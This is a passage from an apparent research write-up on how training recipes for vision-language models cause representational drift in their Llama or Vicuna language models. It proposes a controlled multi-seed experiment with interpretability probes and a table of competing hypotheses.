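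Llama 3.1 was also less confident, giving its answers an average probability of 0.73, compared with 1.0 for both older models. Its average confidence was closer to its accuracy, but that doesn't show that its more confident answers were more often right.

These results do not measure drift, because the study does not compare the VLMs with their text-only versions, which may already have differed in the same ways. The VLMs also differ in more than their Llama generation. The Llama 3.1 model was instruction-tuned, while the other two were base models. The caption stage also trained the vision encoder, so the three VLMs ended up with different encoders.

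### Linking the recipe to drift

Several recent studies have done parts of the experiment needed to link training choices to changes inside the language model. *Projector Is All You Train* (Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff, 2026) compared projector-only training with joint training for models that take 3D objects as input, using several language models. Training only the projector gave strong results and processed examples about twice as fast, while joint training weakened abilities the language model already had. The study measured this loss with benchmarks and did not examine features or circuits.

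*Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) compares two robot models built on Qwen2.5-VL 3B with the same recipe, except that only one has a frozen vision encoder. An alignment score computed from the language model's output features was 38 to 49 percent lower with the frozen encoder. Freezing one component can evidently affect another, although the two checkpoints came from different points in training (step 30,000 for the frozen encoder and step 10,000 for the other).

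Other studies show what controls to use. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) trained small models with three random seeds per condition. It also notes that switching from text-only to multimodal training changes the language data as well as adding images. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* included a text-only control, and its multimodal models scored within a point of that control on text.

The full experiment would take fairly little compute with Prismatic's code. Karamcheti and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model trains in less than nine hours on eight A100 graphics processors. Their code fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so two runs can differ in just one choice. They have already released one-stage models and versions with a trained encoder on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. For the 13-billion-parameter two-stage model, they also released the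 alignment-stage projector and the training log.

The experiment could compare six versions, all starting from Vicuna v1.5 7B.

| Version | What learns | Input | Already trained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Projector | Images and text | No |
| LoRA | Projector, LoRA in the language model | Images and text | No |
| One stage | Projector, language model | Images and text | Yes |
| Two stages | Projector, then both | Images and text | Yes |
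| Trained encoder | Everything | Images and text | Yes |
| Text control | Language model | Written descriptions in place of images | No |

The text control needs written descriptions of the images because most of the questions make no sense without a picture. A model trained on "What color is his shirt?" with neither an image nor a description would learn to guess, and that would also change the language model.

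Each version needs at least three runs, with the same three seeds used for every version. Three versions already have one run each, so 15 runs would remain, which would take about a week on one machine with eight processors.

For the text probes, researchers would give every version and the original Vicuna the same passages of ordinary prose. They would measure the distance between hidden states, the error of an SAE trained on Vicuna, and the overlap between the attention heads that find a missing name in a sentence, and they would run MMLU and IFEval. For the image probes, they would give every version the same photographs and questions, and test SAE features and steering vectors from Vicuna on the visual tokens. They would also feed each version's visual tokens to the original Vicuna, to separate the effects of the new weights from those of the new input. Finally, they could refit SAEs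 as Batra and colleagues did, and do the same on Vicuna as a baseline.

If d(a, s) is the drift on plain text in version a with seed s, the drift that comes from images and not just from further training is

excess drift(a) = (1/3) Σₛ [d(a, s) − d(text control, s)]

The frozen version must have d = 0 on plain text, so it can be used to check the measuring code. The other results would be evidence for or against several disputed views.

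| View | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A random projector damages the language model | One-stage version drifts more than the two-stage one, mainly in the first few hundred updates | Equal or less drift |
| Images change how the model handles text | Clear excess drift | Text control drifts just as much |
| LoRA protects text ability | Less drift and better text scores at equal image scores | Less drift only when image scores are also lower |
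| Text tools fail on visual tokens because the input is unfamiliar | Tools fail just as often in the frozen version | Tools work in the frozen version and fail in the trained ones |
| Drift breaks text circuits | Name-finding heads change as hidden states move | The same heads still do the job despite large drift |

The two-stage version is also trained on extra captions, so the first comparison would need a seventh version trained on those captions with its language model unfrozen.

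With three seeds per recipe, researchers can detect only large effects. Even if two recipes caused the same drift on average, the one expected to drift more would do so in all three pairs of runs one time in eight by chance. Researchers would need more seeds unless the gap between recipes was much larger than the gap between runs of the same recipe.
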